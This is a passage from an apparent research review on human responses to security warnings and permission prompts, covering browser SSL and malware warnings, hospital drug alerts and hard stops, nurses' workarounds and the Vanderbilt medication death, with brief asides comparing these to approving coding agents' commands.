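Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this against 25,405,944 malware, phishing and SSL warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share data. Malware warnings are about sites that can infect a computer, and phishing warnings are about sites that trick people into giving away information such as passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a private connection to the right server. The table gives the share of each kind that users overrode.

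| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six kinds of warning, and Firefox users turned back from more than nine in ten malware warnings. These figures don't justify concluding that users ignore warnings. Users were also right to treat the kinds differently, because nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a misconfigured but harmless website could easily cause an SSL warning. Overriding a false alarm may be sensible, and Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which SSL warnings came from real attacks.

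The gap between the browsers for SSL warnings is harder to explain. Sample size can't account for a difference of 37 percentage points, even though the Firefox figure comes from only 10,976 warnings in a test version, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome. The number of clicks may not explain it either. Firefox required three clicks to continue past an SSL warning and Chrome one, but Chrome required more clicks than Firefox for malware and phishing warnings, and its users still overrode more of them. Akhawe and Felt suspect that people decide when they see the warning, and that another click or two seldom changes their mind.

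Part of the gap comes from what each browser counted. Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its override rate excluded those cases. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 percentage points of the gap. Firefox also remembered a decision to continue, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit. If someone turned back from one site but visited another nine times despite its warning, Firefox would record one override in two warnings (50%) and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%).

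Users also showed signs of fatigue. Chrome users overrode 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer, the most common SSL error, but only 57.4% of those about expired certificates. About half of the overrides of the more common warning came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Still, in Firefox's final dialog, users unticked the box for remembering the exception 21.3% of the time, which suggests that some were thinking about the decision and didn't fully trust the site even as they went ahead.

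Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users overrode 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. The order was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. Still, it gives no reason to assume that programmers will read warnings more carefully than other people.

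Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher override rates, often well over half. Akhawe and Felt attribute some of the difference to the laboratory setting. They describe a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 53% of all participants continued past an SSL warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. This strengthens the suspicion that Anthropic's paid testers approved more dangerous commands than developers would in their own projects.

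### A better design and a longer memory

Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) describes a version with short, plain text and "opinionated design", which uses visual cues to steer people to the safe choice. A bright blue button led back to safety. To continue, users had to click "Advanced" and then a plain grey link.

The researchers tested the text and the design separately, with more than 4,000 warnings in each group. Users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with the new text in the old design, and 58.3% of those with both the new text and the new design. After Google released the new warning to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so the gain wasn't just a response to something new.

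Many people still misunderstood the new warning, though. In a survey, 49.2% correctly said that ignoring it might let a hacker read their email, rather than infect their computer with malware. That was better than the 37.7% for Chrome's old text, but no better than guessing between the two answers. Microsoft's jump from 13% to 83% in its UAC tests is therefore weak evidence of how people would behave, since their understanding of a prompt can change without their behavior changing, and vice versa.

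The design made people more cautious but not better at telling attacks from false alarms, so it presumably turned some of them away from harmless websites too. That often matters little when someone is browsing and can go elsewhere. It would matter more to a person who needs the blocked action to finish a job, and a blue button might have less effect on that person.

Google also studied how often people saw the same warning. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to six policies for remembering a decision to continue to a site despite a warning. They ran the experiment for three months so that even the longest-remembered decisions could expire, then recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days. They also measured a "regret rate", how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they saw it again.

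| How long Chrome remembered the decision | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| Until the browser closed | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Weinberger and Felt chose one week because longer periods left too many people stuck with a decision they might have reversed. The rate would have risen even if nobody read the warnings more carefully, because remembering decisions removes repeated overrides from the count, as with the site visited nine times. The main benefit was to remove many warnings that people had already decided to override, while causing modest regret.

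A remembered decision is an allow rule, and Chrome's were unusually limited. Each covered one certificate problem on one website and expired after a week, or sooner if the site presented a valid certificate. The rule that lets a coding agent run any Python program has none of these limits.

### Attention over days and weeks

Override rates alone can't show whether people have stopped looking at warnings. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this directly by scanning the brains of 15 people while tracking their eyes, once a day for five days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also included pictures that appeared only once, to distinguish habituation to a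 repeated image from general tiredness.

Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings recurred, and people's eyes stopped at fewer places on them. Within a day, each repeat of an unchanging warning reduced the number of eye fixations by about 0.31, compared with about 0.20 for a varying one. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanning study by some of the same researchers (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), had found a sharp drop in brain activity by the second viewing.

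Viewing 160 warnings a day in a scanner isn't much like ordinary computer use, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. They asked 102 students to install and rate three apps each weekday from an app store built for the study. They told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and the students passed a quiz on the list before starting. The students saw an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, and 37% of these included a forbidden permission.

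At first, both groups of students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, the group whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while the group whose warnings changed in appearance refused 76%.

Some of the decline may have come from learning rather than inattention. The instructions warned that students who reviewed too many dangerous apps might lose course credit, and those who installed a few without consequences may have decided the threat was empty. Such learning can't easily explain the 21-point gap, because the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random and gave both the same instructions. The varying warnings may also have lost some of their effect after more than three weeks. Still, attention to the unchanging warning fell sharply even though more than a third of the warnings mattered, a far higher share than most approvers see.

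Chrome's redesigned SSL warning didn't lose its effect over several months, although its appearance never changed. Most Chrome users saw one SSL warning a month or fewer, while the students saw almost five permission warnings a day. The two groups and their tasks differed in many ways, but the contrast fits the idea that a rare warning can keep people's attention without design tricks. Developers who get a prompt every few seconds are interrupted far more often than the students were.

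### Chrome's new prompt for insecure sites

In October 2026 Google adopted a form of default-deny in Chrome by making the browser ask all users for permission before connecting to a site without encryption, as announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). Anyone on the network path between the user and an unencrypted site can read or alter the page. The setting had been optional since 2022, according to *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026).

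Google had waited until few sites would trigger the prompt. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted connections rose from about 30–45% of page visits in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. Even then, a prompt for every remaining insecure visit would have appeared about once in 50 page visits. Google therefore left out private addresses, such as those of home routers and company intranets, where an attacker would have to be on the same local network. It also asked the companies responsible for the most insecure traffic to switch to HTTPS.

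In a trial with a small share of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Vista had started with prompts in half of all sessions, while developers were still fixing their programs. Google could wait until warnings were rare because websites were already moving to encryption, whereas Microsoft used the prompts to push developers to make their fixes.

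Chrome keeps these warnings rare partly by remembering each decision for 15 days and restarting that period at every visit, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*. Someone who uses an insecure site every day may therefore see the warning only once, although an attacker could tamper with the site on any later visit. This is closer to the permanent exceptions that Weinberger and Felt rejected than to their one-week limit. Thompson and colleagues report how often the warning appeared but not how many people continued past it, so it is unclear whether people give this rare prompt more thought than Vista's users gave theirs.

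## Drug-order alerts in hospitals

Following a false warning can do more harm in a hospital than in a web browser, because the patient may be treated late or get a less suitable drug. Hospitals have studied how doctors respond to drug-order alerts for more than 20 years, and researchers tested one block on drug orders in a randomized trial.

### How ordering software checks a prescription

When a doctor enters a drug order, the software checks whether the drug interacts badly with the patient's other drugs, whether the patient has a relevant allergy, and whether the dose is within the normal range. Many systems also check laboratory results, because a normal dose can be too much for someone whose kidneys work poorly.

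At the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, an allergy alert can appear for the drug on the patient's allergy list, another drug in the same class, or one in a related group. For example, a morphine allergy triggers an alert for codeine. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts in 2023 concerned the exact drug on the list.

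Alerts also differ in how much they hold up the doctor. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive alerts, which need no response, from interruptive alerts, which do. Doctors can override most interruptive alerts, often by picking a reason from a list. A hard stop blocks the order until the doctor does something else, such as phoning the pharmacy.

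Hospital drug-ordering systems mostly allow orders by default, and even when a rule flags an order, the doctor can usually override the alert. Only a hard stop blocks by default, and only the orders it covers. Hard stops also apply only to ordering, and nurses have their own overrides at medicine cabinets and barcode scanners.

### How often doctors override alerts

The most quoted figure is that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), who found 17 papers, nine of them with override rates. The 49% is the initial override rate for one kind of allergy alert at a Boston teaching hospital, where it rose to 73% over five years. The 96% is for medium-severity interaction alerts in Boston primary care.

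The 49–96% range leaves out some lower override rates. Van der Sijs and colleagues mention as an exception one hospital where doctors overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses. They also exclude rates from Montreal of 35% for interaction alerts and 43% for contraindication alerts, because the software there counted some of those alerts under a separate heading. The range comes from a handful of older systems with different alerts, so it's a poor guide to how often doctors will override any particular alert.

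Newer studies give a similar range. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reported an override rate of 92% for 7,098 interaction alerts. Some individual systems have higher rates. In Alabama, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in a year. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that primary care clinicians in New York accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts.

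Doctors accept some other alerts much more often. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied practices that had screened out many unimportant drug-interaction alerts, and doctors there accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* that doctors at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, accepted 62.6% of alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers.

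| Study | Setting | Alerts about | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancker and colleagues | New York primary care, 2010–2013 | Interactions and allergies | Over 99% |
| Masud and colleagues | Alabama hospital, 2023 | Allergies | 98.9% |
| Slight and colleagues | Harvard-affiliated primary care, 2009–2011 | Interactions, after screening | 60% |
| Massmann and colleagues | Sanford Health, 2020–2024 | Genes and painkillers | 37.4% |

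The Sanford alerts had the advantage of giving doctors genetic information they were unlikely to remember and offering naproxen, a painkiller that suits these patients. They also removed the original order by default, so doctors had to choose deliberately to keep the drug. The patient's prescription history made a big difference too. Doctors accepted 96.1% of alerts for patients who had never been prescribed one of these painkillers, but only 25.1% for those last prescribed one less than 409 days earlier.

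Accepting an alert isn't always good for the patient, though. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the doctor ordered a different kind of painkiller, such as an opioid, which has serious risks of its own. They think many of those patients would have received an opioid anyway, as part of a standard group of orders.

### When an override is a mistake

Many overrides are justified. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, the allergy record may be wrong, or the benefit may outweigh a risk that the doctor can monitor. To measure how often overrides are justified, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts and judge each decision. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

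The type of alert explains some of that spread. In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, judges considered 92% of allergy alert overrides appropriate but only 12% of interaction alert overrides. Yet Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of a sample of interaction alert overrides appropriate, though their sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. The judges may have used different standards. Doctors often override an interaction alert on the grounds that they "will monitor" the patient, and a judge who accepts this promise will approve more overrides than one who checks whether the doctor kept it.

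Few overridden alerts are followed by harm. Van der Sijs and colleagues cite three studies in which 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts were followed by an adverse event, which includes harm from drugs that doctors were right to prescribe. In the two studies that assessed whether the harm was preventable, preventable harm followed 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. But with tens of thousands of alerts a year, 0.8% would mean hundreds of avoidable injuries.

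In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), pharmacists checked 647 alerts from the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany, nearly all of which the software had graded as severe. They found 535 factually correct, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, the software correctly warned that two drugs together can raise potassium levels, but the patient's potassium was normal. Someone who dismissed all 647 alerts unread would have been right about 84% of the time, but would have missed all 105 relevant ones.

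The override rate is therefore less informative than whether doctors can still pick out the important alerts. In a New York hospital that van der Sijs and colleagues include, doctors overrode 68% of alerts about doses for kidney patients but only 48% of those that reviewers found correct, so they could tell the alerts apart to some extent. There was hardly any sign of this in Alabama, where doctors overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often know when an alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as whichever one is already selected. Picking reasons this way is rubber-stamp approval, even if most of the orders were fine.

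### More alerts, or the same alerts again?

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The first is overload, in which people with too much to take in can't pick out the alerts that matter. The second is desensitization, in which people get used to an alert over time. The median clinician received about 970 drug alerts a year and 4,200 reminders about things like vaccinations and blood tests.

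The clearest results come from the reminders, because clinicians accepted so few drug alerts that the rate had little room to fall further. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, for example 14% instead of 20%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. It did not detectably vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had.

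The results therefore support the idea that repeated alerts and the number of alerts in a visit cause fatigue, but not that general workload does. They also don't support desensitization over time. The researchers followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere.

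Even the effect of repetition may not be due to fatigue. After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. But if two drugs have caused a patient no trouble for a year, it is sensible to override the same alert at each renewal. The study was also observational, and one result doesn't fit the overload theory. Clinicians who got more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect this reflects some unmeasured difference between the clinicians' patients.

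Timing may also matter. The reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, staff said they quickly dismissed such alerts because they had opened the record "with a very specific goal" and the alert was about something else.

The evidence against desensitization is weaker than the evidence for repetition, because it comes from only six reminders and 46 clinicians, who were already seeing thousands of other alerts. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite a study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Vance and colleagues also found a clear decline within three weeks in their phone experiment. It seems likely that people tire of an unchanging alert in at least some settings, and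 that these six reminders were too few to show it.

### A randomized trial of a near hard stop

The closest thing to a controlled test of blocking by default took place at two Philadelphia hospitals. It involved warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned doctors who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing both.

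*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. In August 2006 the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to two groups. In one group, the software blocked an order for either drug if the patient was already on the other, and showed the doctor a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. In the other group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the doctor, as before. The researchers recorded when an alert would have appeared.

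It was a "nearly" hard stop because doctors could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. They entered that reason for only seven alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the doctor didn't order the drug again within 10 minutes.

| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
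| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts (shown or only recorded) | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 57% | 13.5% |

The block halved the share of alerts without the desired response, from 86.5% to 43%. Strom and Schinnar also report that, after adjustment, doctors facing the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in the odds, which makes the effect sound larger than the halving does. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily became less effective, though the groups still differed at the end.

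But the block also delayed or prevented treatment that four patients needed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, never got it as a preventive treatment. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. In the four patients' records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But alerts had appeared for only 52 patients in this group, so one in 13 of them had treatment delayed or missed.

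The university's ethics board was at first so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. After the four cases, the board stopped the trial about a month early. According to Penn Medicine, the hospitals went back to having pharmacists call doctors who ordered both drugs.

The trial shows that a block with an inconvenient override can stop many orders that a phone call from a pharmacist doesn't stop within 10 minutes. The time limit may have exaggerated the block's advantage, because a call didn't count as a success if the pharmacist rang after half an hour and the doctor then cancelled the order. Some doctors who met the block may also have got their order through by phoning the pharmacy, which the researchers might have counted as a success for the block. The measure could also have understated the block's effect, since a doctor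 who obeyed the message by stopping the antibiotic might then have ordered warfarin again, which could have counted against the block.

The trial also didn't compare the block with an ordinary alert that doctors could override with a click, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from removing the easy override and how much from showing a message during ordering. Most importantly, the researchers didn't establish whether fewer patients bled. Strom and Schinnar accept that it's unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The trial was stopped because of known delays, although nobody knew how much bleeding the block had prevented.

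The delays happened even though doctors could get around the block with a phone call, which is a small effort compared with leaving a patient without a drug for three days. Perhaps some doctors took "completely prohibited" literally, or meant to call and forgot, or assumed that someone else would deal with it. The override could help only if someone noticed that the patient still needed the drug.

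An Australian hospital group had a similar problem with a time-based hard stop. Antibiotic orders there end after five days unless a doctor renews them or switches off the stop. *"Antibiotic hardstop" on electronic prescribing* (Galimam, Panozzo and colleagues, 2022) compared 100 patients before the change with 100 after it and found that courses of treatment became about two days shorter. The hospitals introduced electronic prescribing at the same time, so the stop may not account for the whole reduction. Of the 34 patients whose orders reached the stop, doctors deliberately ended treatment for 12, continued it for 10 and switched 10 to tablets. The other two accidentally missed antibiotics, one for 24 hours and the other for 48. Contributing causes included thin weekend staffing and a computer outage. No harm to either patient was recorded.

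### Most studies find that alerts improve prescribing

Most studies of drug alerts' effects have found that they help, although override rates of 90% or more make them look useless. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies and found that prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). Eleven of the studies also reported on patients' health, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

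Both findings can be true. If doctors override 90 out of 100 alerts and correct dangerous orders in response to the other 10, the override rate is 90% and 10 patients are safer. A study of prescribing measures the 10 corrections, while a study of overrides mostly counts the 90 alerts that changed nothing. Neither figure measures how much those 90 interruptions burden doctors.

The more rigorous studies found benefits less often, though. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomized trials (62%), compared with 50 of the 56 other studies (89%). Most of the other studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of the 56 accounted for seasonal changes. Bell and colleagues also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish positive results. An earlier review, by Page and colleagues in 2017, found a benefit in only 53% of studies.

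The Philadelphia trial is one of the eight successes because the block changed what doctors ordered. Bell and colleagues record the delays it caused separately, under patient outcomes. That classification is fair, but it means "improved prescribing" can include an alert that an ethics board thought too risky to continue. Even so, eight successes in 13 randomized trials are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors ignore all alerts. Alerts that drew on laboratory results improved prescribing in 9 of 11 studies where the reviewers could isolate the effect, while interaction alerts did so in only 5 of 10.

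### Removing bad alerts

A few bad alerts can cause a large share of the overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of the overrides. The study excluded interaction and allergy alerts and covered the rest, such as reminders to complete paperwork. Staff overrode the worst 11 about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the others.

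The causes were often mundane. One alert, a reminder for doctors to verify a patient's medicines, appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis of depression, whatever the patient was in hospital for. A third, about isolating infectious patients, began appearing far more often in April 2023. Nobody had changed the software, but Mayo had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. The hospital couldn't delete all of the worst alerts, because it needed several to meet regulatory requirements.

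Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. The pharmacists may have paid no more attention than before, because removing half of the alerts, all of them ones they always overrode, would have produced the same change. That would still have saved them many unnecessary clicks.

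Allergy alerts look like the easiest to cut. At the Alabama hospital, 70% were for a drug the patient had received before. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts by checking for this, but they haven't tested such a filter.

The lower figure seems much safer because it covers patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which suggests that they tolerated it. The higher figure adds patients who had received it only before then, and that earlier dose may have caused the reaction in some of them. Even the lower figure may include patients who were harmed when they got the drug again, because a record of the dose alone doesn't show its outcome. A filter might not restore doctors' attention by itself, because they also overrode 98.8% of alerts for drugs the patient had no record of receiving.

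Interaction alerts may be harder to prune. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts: Limited Opportunities for Doing It Safely* (2008) describes a Dutch study in which researchers asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists which frequently overridden interaction alerts the hospital could turn off.

### Tailoring alerts by severity and patient

Hospitals can also reserve interruptions for the most serious risks, though this works only if the severity grades are right. In one setting, doctors overrode 27% of alerts about serious overdoses, compared with 53% of those about lesser ones. But in the Boston primary care study that van der Sijs and colleagues include, doctors overrode 89% of the most serious interaction alerts and 85% of the least serious, so they apparently found the grades of little use.

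Careful tailoring didn't rid the Erlangen hospital of irrelevant alerts. Before introducing its software, the hospital reviewed 19 types of check. It let four of them interrupt doctors, made three available at the click of a button and switched off the other 12. Patients still had a median of nine alerts each, counting those behind the button, and most of the alerts classed as severe didn't matter. A 2024 randomized trial by Bakker and colleagues, included in the review by Bell and colleagues, had more encouraging results. Alerts tailored to intensive care reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations and shortened patients' stays there.

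At Sanford, whether a patient had recently taken the drug predicted doctors' responses much better than the severity of the genetic risk did. Doctors overrode 30% of alerts for patients with the riskiest form of the gene and 39% for those with a milder form, a far smaller gap than the one between patients new to the drugs and those who had taken them recently. Massmann and colleagues suggest having the software check earlier prescriptions before it shows an alert. That would remove many alerts that doctors override, but a patient who has taken a risky painkiller for a year may still be in danger from it, so the hospital would need to check that the first decision was sound.

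Erlangen also has pharmacists who join ward rounds once a week, check the alerts and raise only the ones that matter. Doctors accepted 92% of the pharmacists' 244 recommendations. Alerts had prompted only 86 of the 244, and the pharmacists found the other 158 problems by reviewing patients' medicines themselves.

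## How nurses work around medicine cabinets and barcode scanners

Many hospitals make nurses pass one check to fetch a drug that a doctor has ordered and another to give it to the patient. These checks are closer to default-deny than the doctors' alerts, because they apply to every dose instead of interrupting only when something looks wrong.

The first is the dispensing cabinet, a locked, computer-controlled cupboard on the ward. It normally withholds a drug until a pharmacist has verified the order, then lists it under the patient's name. An emergency may leave no time for that, so nurses can use an override to take drugs before the pharmacist's review.

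The second gate is a barcode scanner at the bedside. The nurse scans the drug's packaging and the patient's wristband, and the software raises an alert if the drug, dose, time or patient doesn't match the order. The nurse can override the alert, or record a dose without scanning at all, by entering a reason.

### Barcodes that won't scan

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied the scanners at a Midwestern academic hospital and four East Coast hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on hospital meetings about the system's problems, and analysed a month of override records from the East Coast hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround, some of which are overrides in the sense used here, and 31 probable causes.

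In that month, nurses overrode the drug check for 10.3% of 307,698 doses and the patient check 4.2% of the time. The table lists the main reasons they entered, and a few overrides count under more than one.

| Reason entered | Drug check | Patient check |
|---|---|---|
| Wouldn't scan, cause not given | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode or wristband missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
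| Pharmacy sent a different dose or form | 1,098 | – |
| Scanning didn't fit the situation, such as a patient in isolation | 259 | 703 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

Nurses mostly blamed the equipment for their overrides, but these reasons are self-reported. "Wouldn't scan" could mean a torn label, a broken scanner or a nurse in a hurry. Nurses said scanning was unnecessary for only four overrides in the month, but few people would admit to thinking that in a hospital's records.

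Still, the researchers saw many of the faults themselves. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some carts were too big for the doorways of patients' rooms, so their alarms went off in the corridor, where the nurse couldn't see them. After some batteries failed, staff kept the rest charging continually, which made them fail sooner. Sometimes a second label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered the barcode itself. In all these cases, the gate blocked or delayed a dose for reasons unrelated to its safety.

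Some workarounds didn't appear in the override records. Nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, supply cupboards and the scanners themselves, or wore them on their sleeves. The software accepts a copy even if the nurse is standing beside the wrong patient. This is worse than an override, which at least records that the check didn't happen. If a hospital made overrides harder without repairing the wristbands, its override rate might fall while more nurses scanned copies.

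The scanners did catch mistakes. Over a later year, 23,828 alerts at the four East Coast hospitals apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with about 38,000 overrides in the month the researchers analysed, or roughly 19 overrides for each apparent correction.

These problems persist with newer equipment. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, lists missing or faulty barcodes and inflexible software among the obstacles. In *I know I shouldn't but …*, another 2025 study, researchers watched nurses memorise patients' details or leave the electronic record in the corridor.

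### The death of Charlene Murphey

On December 26, 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old recovering from a brain bleed, was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping colleagues across the unit and training a new nurse, went to get it.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), a federal inspection report with the hospital's reply, records that a pharmacist verified the order at 2:49 pm and Vaught took a drug from the cabinet at 2:59, so the sedative had been available without an override for ten minutes. But Vaught searched for "VE", and the cabinet listed drugs by their generic names, so Versed didn't appear. She switched to the override, typed "VE" again and chose the first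 drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

She gave the injection and left. At 3:29 the hospital put out an emergency call for Murphey, who died the next day.

According to prosecutors' documents described in NPR's *As a nurse faces prison for a deadly error, her colleagues worry*, Vaught overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug. A red box on the cabinet's screen also said that overrides were for urgent orders. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder that must be mixed with liquid. Vaught read the mixing instructions on the vial without rereading the drug's name. The vial's cap was labelled "Warning: Paralyzing Agent".

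Vaught looked for a barcode scanner, the second safeguard, in the radiology department and found none, according to *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022), an analysis by UF Health, the University of Florida's hospital system. A scan would probably have shown that the vial didn't match the order. Vanderbilt was still extending scanners to more departments and hadn't reached radiology.

### Recklessness or routine?

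Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and treated the override as central to the case. *Homicide trial for ex-nurse's medication error goes to jury* (Loller, 2022) reports that they quoted what she had told investigators: "I shouldn't have overridden, because it wasn't an emergency." A nurse consultant testified that Vaught had also fallen below professional standards by not reading the drug's name and not staying to watch the patient (Advisory Board, 2022). The district attorney's office said in a statement that the jury had included several health professionals (The Vanderbilt Hustler, 2022).

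Vaught accepted responsibility for the mistake but said the blame wasn't hers alone. She told the state nursing board that a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets and that Vanderbilt had instructed nurses to use overrides to avoid the delays. In testimony reported by NPR, she said nurses needed an override even to get a patient's bag of fluids. She said Murphey's care alone required at least 20 overrides in three days.

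Other testimony partly supports her. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that a former Vanderbilt nurse, testifying for the prosecution, said all the hospital's nurses were having delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get past them. But Vanderbilt's medication safety officer testified that the hospital had fixed the technical faults weeks before the death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread, and none of the testimony includes a count of overrides from the cabinets' records.

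These accounts are compatible, because nurses who had spent months overriding the cabinets might have continued after the faults ended. The cabinet wasn't delaying Murphey's sedative, but a drug missing from the screen looks the same whether the pharmacist is slow, the software is broken or the nurse has typed a brand name. If the override usually solves the problem, the nurse has little reason to find out the cause.

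But routine explains why Vaught overrode the cabinet much better than it explains why she injected the drug without reading the label. Even if every nurse at Vanderbilt overrode the cabinet daily, they may still have read the labels. On the other hand, so much depended on her reading the label because the cabinet offered a paralysing drug to someone who had typed two letters, and radiology had no scanner. UF Health, whose insurance programme covers its own nurses, wrote that Vaught "was NOT reckless — she was human". The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, argued in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that such an error could happen anywhere, because many hospitals had the same weaknesses.

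In March 2022 a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge gave her three years' probation, with the conviction to be expunged if she completed it, according to KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*. She had already lost her nursing licence.

Vanderbilt received no punishment, although a state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The law required the hospital to report the error to regulators, but it hadn't done so, and Murphey's death certificate listed natural causes. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip the following year.

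### How an emergency override becomes routine

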